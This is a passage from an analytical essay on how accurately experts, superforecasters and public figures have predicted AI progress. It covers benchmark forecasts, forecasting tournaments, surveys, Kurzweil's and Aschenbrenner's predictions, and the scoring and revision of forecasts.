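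The score is this sensitive because of how he rounded. When a forecast fell between two of the stated probabilities, he usually took the lower one, so 24 of the 32 tasks counted as forecasts of 10%. Whenever one of these tasks changes from "not done" to "done", the average gets worse by 0.025. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.215. By that standard, the researchers showed a little skill under the first set of verdicts and almost none under the second. The comparison is harsh, since nobody in 2016 knew the 31% and the rounding made the researchers' score worse. The finding about overall pace holds up better, because their actual forecasts scored better than the versions with earlier or later dates under all three sets of verdicts.

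The word "feasible" is also a problem. Researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat people at the game Angry Birds by then. Levermore scored this as a miss because no system had done it, but the most likely reason none had is that no laboratory had seriously tried.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When the survey asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty hit, the median answer was ten years away. When it asked for the chance within ten years, the median was 27.5%. Levermore scored only the first type of question, because none of the dates in the second type had arrived. The researchers surveyed might have got a different score on the second type, even though it was logically the same question.

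### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a more precise test in August 2021, when he commissioned forecasts through the forecasting company Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022, but the best system scored 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that he and the AI experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

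He then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters answered a month later, when his forecasts were already online, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. He had warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

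A good forecast can come from bad reasoning, so Steinhardt also checked his reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed happened. But he had forgotten that future models would train on more data as well as being larger, and that a new system could lack some of its predecessor's advantages. Because there were only two results, this check is arguably better evidence of his understanding than the percentiles are.

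One reader of the post who had taken part in two of the forecasting efforts Steinhardt compared said he declined to answer one of the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. When experts beat generalists on questions about AI companies' products, some of their lead may come from inside information.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of superforecasters against AI experts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that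 the organizers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone could revise again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the results on four measures of AI progress:

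| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results are not independent, because MATH and the Olympiad both test competition mathematics and better language models raised all the scores. If we count the results as a single observation, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

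Some of the superforecasters' errors came from not knowing how good AI already was. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt found that in the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, when many had heard about Minerva, but not by enough.

The experts' lead on AI did not carry over to the whole tournament, where superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost the same accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. One reason may be that the experts also expected faster change in climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate there. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity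 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was about 0.01 million.

The climate experts were different people, so their misses don't count directly against the AI specialists. But the misses raise the possibility that people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and that the AI specialists happened to work on one that did. A test that covered only AI could not show whether they did well because of this tendency or because they knew more.

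Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because some individual errors cancel out. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

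How badly this result reflects on human judgement depends heavily on the mix of questions. The institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change works very well for a question about the use of nuclear weapons, but it would have been terrible for MATH, where one model added 43 points in a single step. The overall comparison therefore doesn't show whether trend lines are more accurate than people on AI questions in particular.

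Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The newsletter and website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the group had short timelines. Respondents included some well-known forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who finished third.

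Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, meaning a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Between 111 and 149 people gave usable ranges for each question.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
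| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

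On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost exactly what good calibration requires. The medians were also close to the outcome on most of the benchmarks, with Cybench the main exception. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI thinks some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, while others had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

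The nearly perfect median forecast on FrontierMath is partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was under way, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The announcement moved the median forecast from about 30% too low to about 10% too high, and pooling the forecasts from before and after it produced a median within one percentage point of the outcome. The pooled median therefore makes the respondents look more accurate than they were either before or after the announcement.

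Respondents did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the figure the survey gave them. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the combined total was already about $6.4 billion. Growth of 3.4-fold from there would give about $22 billion, so the outdated starting point explains some of the miss, but most of it came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year. Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, but few of the written explanations suggested that they had.

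Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to increase more than fourfold, but it rose only slightly. Some had predicted a surge of worry about jobs and safety. Epoch AI suspects that many picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%, so the error may be weak evidence of how well they understood public opinion.

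The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, although three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

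### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026

The AI Digest respondents volunteered for a survey about fast AI progress. The LEAP panel is more varied. Murphy and colleagues report that it has 339 experts from several fields, and that the organizers compare the experts' forecasts with those of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In November and December 2025, experts in the LEAP survey forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports median expert forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 roughly five years early.

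This miss is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set contained only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the top four models had each solved one problem at the time of the survey, and that together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that can solve a fifth of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The question was also about the best score of any model, and a high score by chance becomes more likely as more models are tested. The median expert's forecast was still too low on the question as written, but five solved problems are weak evidence of how quickly programming ability had improved.

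In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so each group expected roughly one doubling by December. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview, which was already above the public's median and just below the other two.

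Both questions close on 31 December 2026 and are about the highest result reached during the year, so the results known in November are only minimums. The bias from early "yes" resolutions therefore applies here too, and interim reports on LEAP will tend to make the panel look too cautious. Even so, the median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro is already too low, whatever happens in December.

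### Patterns across the studies

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. The researchers surveyed in 2016 got the overall pace about right, and the AI Digest respondents expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. An analysis of Metaculus's earlier AI questions found weak signs that its users had expected more progress than occurred. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that the crowd's Brier score on 64 yes-or-no questions was 0.207, not far below the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a simulation showed that even if all the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right, its score would have been worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation ignores any correlation between outcomes, which could make the score vary even more by chance.

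In almost every study, some forecasters started from an outdated picture of what AI could already do. Hypermind's forecasters predicted a lower MMLU score than two existing methods could probably have achieved together, and the superforecasters in the XPT overlooked Minerva at first. Some AI Digest respondents based their SWE-bench Verified forecasts on a best score of 55%, when o3 had already reached about 72%. AI researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey also thought AI was years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later, and at least one that an AI system had already done.

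A reader can easily check for this kind of error, long before any question resolves, by asking what a forecaster thinks AI can do today. A bad answer is a warning sign about that person's five-year forecasts, though the revenue question shows that people who know what AI can do now may still forecast poorly.

Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasters seems to support trusting people who follow AI closely. He put Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts in the XPT, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The XPT had not asked about 2023, so he judged its participants' 2024 forecasts against Metaculus's newer ones. An outcome should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. On MATH the chances were 25% and 15%.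 The eventual results supported his ordering of the two XPT groups. But he was grading himself, on two questions, and people who publish forecasts about their own field are probably more confident in them than most of their colleagues would be.

Which group expects faster progress has also changed since then. In late 2025, LEAP's experts still tended to expect more progress than its superforecasters when the groups disagreed. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If AI keeps advancing quickly, superforecasters may do better than experts on this question. Their poor results in the XPT don't show that they will always forecast AI progress poorly.

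The AI Digest survey offers the most useful comparison for timelines, because people with different views on HLMI answered the same short-term questions. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their forecasts on the five benchmarks scored −0.014 on average, against 0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results did not favour either group.

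Even a clear winner might not have settled much, because people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree partly about the gap between benchmarks and real work, which Naam also stresses. RE-Bench, for instance, is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its tasks give quick, clear feedback and mostly have to be done one at a time. Real research involves huge codebases and many parallel tasks.

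The revenue result shows that customers were paying for AI far sooner than even a group with short timelines had expected, which is evidence that the systems were useful outside benchmarks. But customers pay for tools that help their staff, so high revenue does not show that AI can replace those staff.

### Flaws in the yardsticks

Small differences in the rules for resolving a question can change the result by more than the gap between competing forecasters. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 deadline, for example, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3% on MATH. The result didn't count under the rules, which did not allow calculators because a program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The calculator rule was in a comment below the question rather than in its main text, and at least one reader missed it. Forecasters who also missed it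 were in effect answering an easier question.

Benchmarks sometimes change before a forecast resolves. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the AI Digest survey's forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the year-end score came from a slightly different test than the one respondents had seen. Epoch AI also had to raise the recorded outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which increased the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13.

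The other benchmarks in that survey had similar problems. On FrontierMath, the starting figure of about 25% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at no more than 18.7%. Respondents who trusted the starting figure would have forecast too high a score even if they had judged the rate of progress correctly. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven tasks and came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have done better, but nobody had tested them, so the median forecast, which nearly matched the final score, may have been too low.

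A flawed benchmark can make an accurate forecast of AI progress look too optimistic, and this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. Respondents expected a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were responsible, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every problem correctly might score no more than about 84%. The respondents may have been right about how good AI would become at repairing software and wrong only about how many correct solutions the tests would accept.

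The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push scores up. Without knowing the size of both effects, nobody can tell whether 80.9% overstates or understates the models' ability. It therefore makes sense to give this question little weight in either direction, and it would be unfair to cite it as evidence that people with short timelines are too optimistic.

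Results from questions that depend on human judgement can be misinterpreted. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one such result when it announced LEAP's first findings, and corrected the report after outside critics explained the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists to predict the panel's own later judgement. A person's estimate of how many colleagues will hold a view is not the same as their probability that the view is true, and confusing the two can make a panel appear to hold a forecast that none of its members made.

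Comparisons between people and AI forecasters are also open to challenge. In July 2026 the institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting systems. According to *The Copier Line*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, pointed out in reply that the human scores all came from a single round in July 2024. The AI systems had two more years to improve after that round.

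Time horizons avoid some of these difficulties, because METR can add harder tasks as AI improves. But each new version of its measurements changes the scale. Kokotajlo and colleagues list the switch to version 1.1 among their reasons for moving to shorter timelines in early 2026, so part of their revision came from a change in measurement and not from new AI systems. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut to a horizon of three and a half hours is about 40 minutes. The medians of LEAP's three groups for the end of 2026 are half an hour apart, so another correction of that size could decide which group comes closest.

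## Grading predictions that individuals made in public

Most well-known predictions about AI come from books, essays and interviews, where people rarely give a probability and often leave out the deadline. Tournament organizers write their questions before anyone answers them, but someone grading these public predictions has to write the questions after the outcome is known. Small decisions about wording can then change the grade a great deal.

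### Turning prose into questions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the classic example of someone whose public predictions have been graded. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. For 2009 he expected intelligent roads to be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer who graded the book counted this as two predictions and marked one false and the other true, according to the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong's account of the grading. A grader who counted it as a single prediction would have marked it false, so the passage can score 50% or 0% depending on how the grader divides it.

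The grader also has to decide what a claim meant. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could contradict. They warn against reading an opponent's claim too broadly or one's own too narrowly. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told a conference that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. John Rennie objects in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that if this only meant that phones and other gadgets would take over some of a computer's jobs, it was already true when Kurzweil said it.

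Other statements are impossible to grade. The blogger Dan Luu, who checked the records of several well-known futurists, left out the physicist Michio Kaku's claims that something "may" happen, because they would be true whether or not it did.

Many claims are partly right. Kurzweil expected personal computers to come in many sizes and shapes by 2009, which they did, and to be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, which is doubtful. Other claims come true late, or for reasons the predictor never considered. He expected most meetings to be remote by 2019. That was false in 2019 and seems to have become true in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. A grader has to choose a cut-off date and decide whether to give any credit for claims that come true after it.

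### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala tried to judge AI timelines as a set. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date if the prediction came from a group. If a predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

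The predicted dates for AI's arrival varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third of the dates (34 of 95) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen dates had already passed, and the time spans in those failed predictions were about as long as in the others. The data did not support a popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test the theory gave a date within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

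The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala probably misread a column, and both agree. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, had ended up in both groups.

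Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's background. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of the predicted dates were 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The groups no longer look identical, though they are very small.

The predicted dates still disagree widely after the correction, so many of them must be badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. Because AI had not arrived by 2012, the only dates that could have been proved wrong by then were those that were too early. The fifteen failures are therefore no evidence about the accuracy of people who expected AI to take a century.

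People who publish a date may also be unrepresentative of researchers in general. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted a whole survey of computer scientists from the 1970s as one prediction, though it covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions of the period. Most respondents apparently thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, so they were more cautious than the people who made public predictions.

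### Kurzweil's score

In January 2010, Kurzweil claimed that 102 of the 108 predictions for 2009 in one of his books were entirely or essentially correct. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he divided the same book into 147 predictions and counted 127 as correct. The number he called only partly correct rose from 3 to 17.

Outside graders were much harsher. Armstrong divided the book's claims about 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers rated them separately. He repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as percentages. Luu instead graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

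| Grader | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The volunteers' figures include statements they called "weakly true". For 2019, they called 52% of the statements plainly false. They all agreed on only five statements, which they judged "false".

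Part of the gap comes from how strictly people read words like "common". Kurzweil predicted displays that project images directly onto the eyes, and he counted the prediction as correct because a few such products existed. He also counted three-dimensional computer chips as commonly used. Rennie replied that the chips were a niche product in 2010, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

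Kurzweil has also been flexible about dates. In 2010, he defended predictions that were a few years late by saying that the book had specified decades, not years. But he later told Fortune (2017) that 78% of his predictions for 2009 had been correct "exactly to the year". He had earlier described the same share as entirely correct by the end of 2009.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The outside scores are good evidence that Kurzweil's own figures were far too high, but they can't show whether he foresaw more than other informed people did in 1999. Whether his record was acceptable depends on how hard the predictions were, and when readers asked what score chance would have produced, nobody had a good answer. For the 2019 grading, Armstrong even told volunteers to ignore difficulty, so that "people will breathe oxygen" would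 count as a success.

### What a hit rate leaves out

The same problem affects the State of AI Report (2026), whose writers are unusually open about their record. Each annual report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the writers grade them in the next report, briefly justifying each verdict. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Their success rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% if partly right predictions earn half a point, and 67% if they earn a full point.

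How good any of these figures is depends on how likely the predictions were to come true. If a well-informed reader would have given each of the 69 predictions a 20% chance, about 14 should have come true, and 33 full hits would be excellent. At 70% each, about 48 should have come true, and 33 would be very poor. The writers say that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They are probably right, but they didn't publish probabilities, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them now.

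About half the predictions in these reports have come fully true, so a reader with no other information might give a new one about a 50% chance. The most recent batch did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

Several of their misses later came true. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They accept the miss, since a forecast without a firm deadline can hardly fail. But a hit rate treats a prediction that came true three years late the same as one that never came true, and the difference matters a lot to someone judging a view of where technology is heading.

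### "Situational Awareness" after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Two years later, one grader checked eight of its main predictions and judged three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The three on track were that AI models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work, that the computing power and efficiency behind the models would keep growing at the rate he predicted, and that investment would accelerate enormously. Another evaluation, from March 2026, found that AI had met the essay's benchmark targets without the shocking leap in ability he had described.

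The one prediction the grader judged wrong was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting lead. The grader estimated that the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind. A reader objected that open models were much further behind, and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage. The grader admitted that the verdict depended on a broad reading of the essay. On a narrower reading, Aschenbrenner had claimed only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which was still true. To avoid shifting his standards later, the grader said he would change his mind if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

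The essay's central claims, about AGI and what would follow it, are among the four without a verdict. Spending and computing power have grown roughly as Aschenbrenner expected, but someone who thought AGI was twenty years away could have expected the same growth. These successes show that he understood the industry well, but they give only modest support to his date for AGI.

### One claim, several verdicts

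The annual list *2025 in AI predictions* includes twelve graded predictions about that year. One was graded correct, one partly correct and the other ten false to some degree, mostly because the people who made them expected too much. The AI Digest respondents forecast the same year and came close on most benchmarks. The listed predictions probably did worse because people who expect something dramatic are more likely to announce it, a tendency the list's compiler acknowledges.

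One of the ten predictions was a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. "False" is an odd grade for a probability, and a Brier score of 0.36 describes the miss better.

Another prediction on the list shows how much a grade depends on wording. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He did not say whose code, or how to count it. The list marks the prediction "false in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. The Information, a technology news site, took the claim to mean all code everywhere and asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it. The chatbot gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI had written 20–25% of the code in use.

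Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction that AI would write 90% of code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that AI wrote about 50% of the code that staff merged into shared projects. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counts scripts run once and thrown away.

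Redwood Research also estimated how badly the prediction missed. Amodei's wording suggested about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of the miss that occurred. A sceptic who had given the prediction a 25% chance would have put 75% on a miss, slightly more than twice as much. Each doubling is worth one bit on a base-2 log score, so the sceptic gains a little over one bit, which is a small penalty for one bold forecast. The larger concern in the post was that Amodei had called the prediction true, since he has an incentive to make both AI progress and his own foresight look impressive.

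The share rose quickly afterwards. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). An Anthropic paper gave a lower figure of over 80% of merged code in May, according to the website VibeCodeHQ (2026). Amodei was therefore right about the direction, but his timing was off by months for code at Anthropic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is much too wide for a six-month prediction. With two extra years, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 couldn't fail until 2029.

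### Lucky predictors

Journalists and readers often discover a forecaster because an earlier prediction came true. Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to five questions, with an even chance of getting each one right. Each person has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 31 people will have perfect records by luck. Only about half of them will get a sixth question right.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have real skill and answer such questions correctly 80% of the time. About seven of them will get all five right, along with about 31 of the other 980. A person with a perfect record is much more likely to be skilled than someone picked at random, but the odds are still almost five to one that the record was luck. After ten questions, only about two skilled people and one lucky one will have perfect records.

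This assumes the questions are independent. If all five depend on whether AI progress speeds up, and everyone bets consistently on either fast or slow progress, about 500 of the 1,000 will get all five right.

One person can also produce an impressive hit by predicting often enough. Someone who makes twenty unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of at least one success to publicize. Critics can likewise pick out only the failures. Kurzweil complained, fairly, when a blogger listed seven of his failed predictions and ignored the rest. Readers need the complete list of predictions to judge either kind of claim.

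Luu's search for good forecasters has a similar weakness. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and all of those he could judge had poor records. For comparison, he added people he remembered as accurate, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got half of his predictions right. Luu found that the accurate group knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while the futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that he chose the accurate group partly for its success. Others may have known just as much and been wrong, and he would have had no reason to remember them.

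### Probabilities, outside graders and bets

Most of these problems would shrink if people published probabilities for clearly defined events with deadlines, because graders could then use proper scoring rules. But few public figures do this, and those who do can still choose questions that suit them.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a set of dated predictions and promised to grade them every January for 32 years (Brooks 2020). He predicted that each event would happen "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or "not in my lifetime", meaning after 2049 (Brooks 2023). Sometimes he gave both an earliest and a latest date. These forms leave little room for argument about deadlines. But "no earlier than 2030" on its own is wrong only if the event happens before 2030, and is equally correct if it happens in 2031 or never. It can therefore show that Brooks was too pessimistic about a technology,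 but not that he was too optimistic.

Outside graders have less reason to flatter the forecaster, but two groups of volunteers who graded the same statements by Kurzweil differed by 12 percentage points. Some graders may also be unaware of recent technology. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested showing graders Kurzweil's defence of each prediction to see how often they changed their verdicts. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them, which would also help when judging predictions by famous experts.

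Neither step solves the problem of judging how difficult a prediction was, because a prediction can look obvious once it has come true. A better idea from the same readers is to ask other people whether they agree with a prediction at the time it is made. Graders could later check whether the forecaster did better than those people, much as a peer score does, though it is too late to do this for predictions from 1999.

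A public bet at least requires two people to agree on terms. Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029. Another bet, for $1,000, is on whether AI will produce any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, with a named mathematician as judge. Appointing a judge avoids a long argument over the definition of "interesting", but the result may depend as much on the judge's taste as on the state of AI.

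Bets reveal less about beliefs than probabilities do. Someone who accepts a bet at even odds thinks his side has a better than 50% chance, but he could believe 51% or 99%. People can also build a good record by choosing their opponents. Luu credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100% accuracy, which Caplan achieved mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. His record shows that he has the useful skill of recognizing bad forecasts, but not that he could have predicted the right date himself.

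Another problem with bets on AGI is that they may pay out when money matters much less. Someone who thinks AGI will make everyone rich, or kill everyone, would expect to gain little from winning, so the people with the most extreme views may have the least reason to bet.

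## What a forecaster's revisions reveal

Forecasters who publish a date for AGI usually change it later, sometimes by decades. Critics take this as a sign that the date was never worth much, while admirers see an open mind. Readers can partly check who is right before AGI arrives, because rational revisions must follow a rule that holds whatever the outcome.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

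A forecaster's probability today must equal the expected value of his probability tomorrow. Suppose he gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, and an important test result is due tomorrow. A good result would raise his forecast to 80%, and a poor one would lower it to 50%. To be consistent, he must think a good result has a one in three chance, because a third of 80% plus two-thirds of 50% is 60%. If he thought the two results equally likely, tomorrow's forecast would average 65%, and he should say 65% today.

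Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this rule into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. When a forecaster goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

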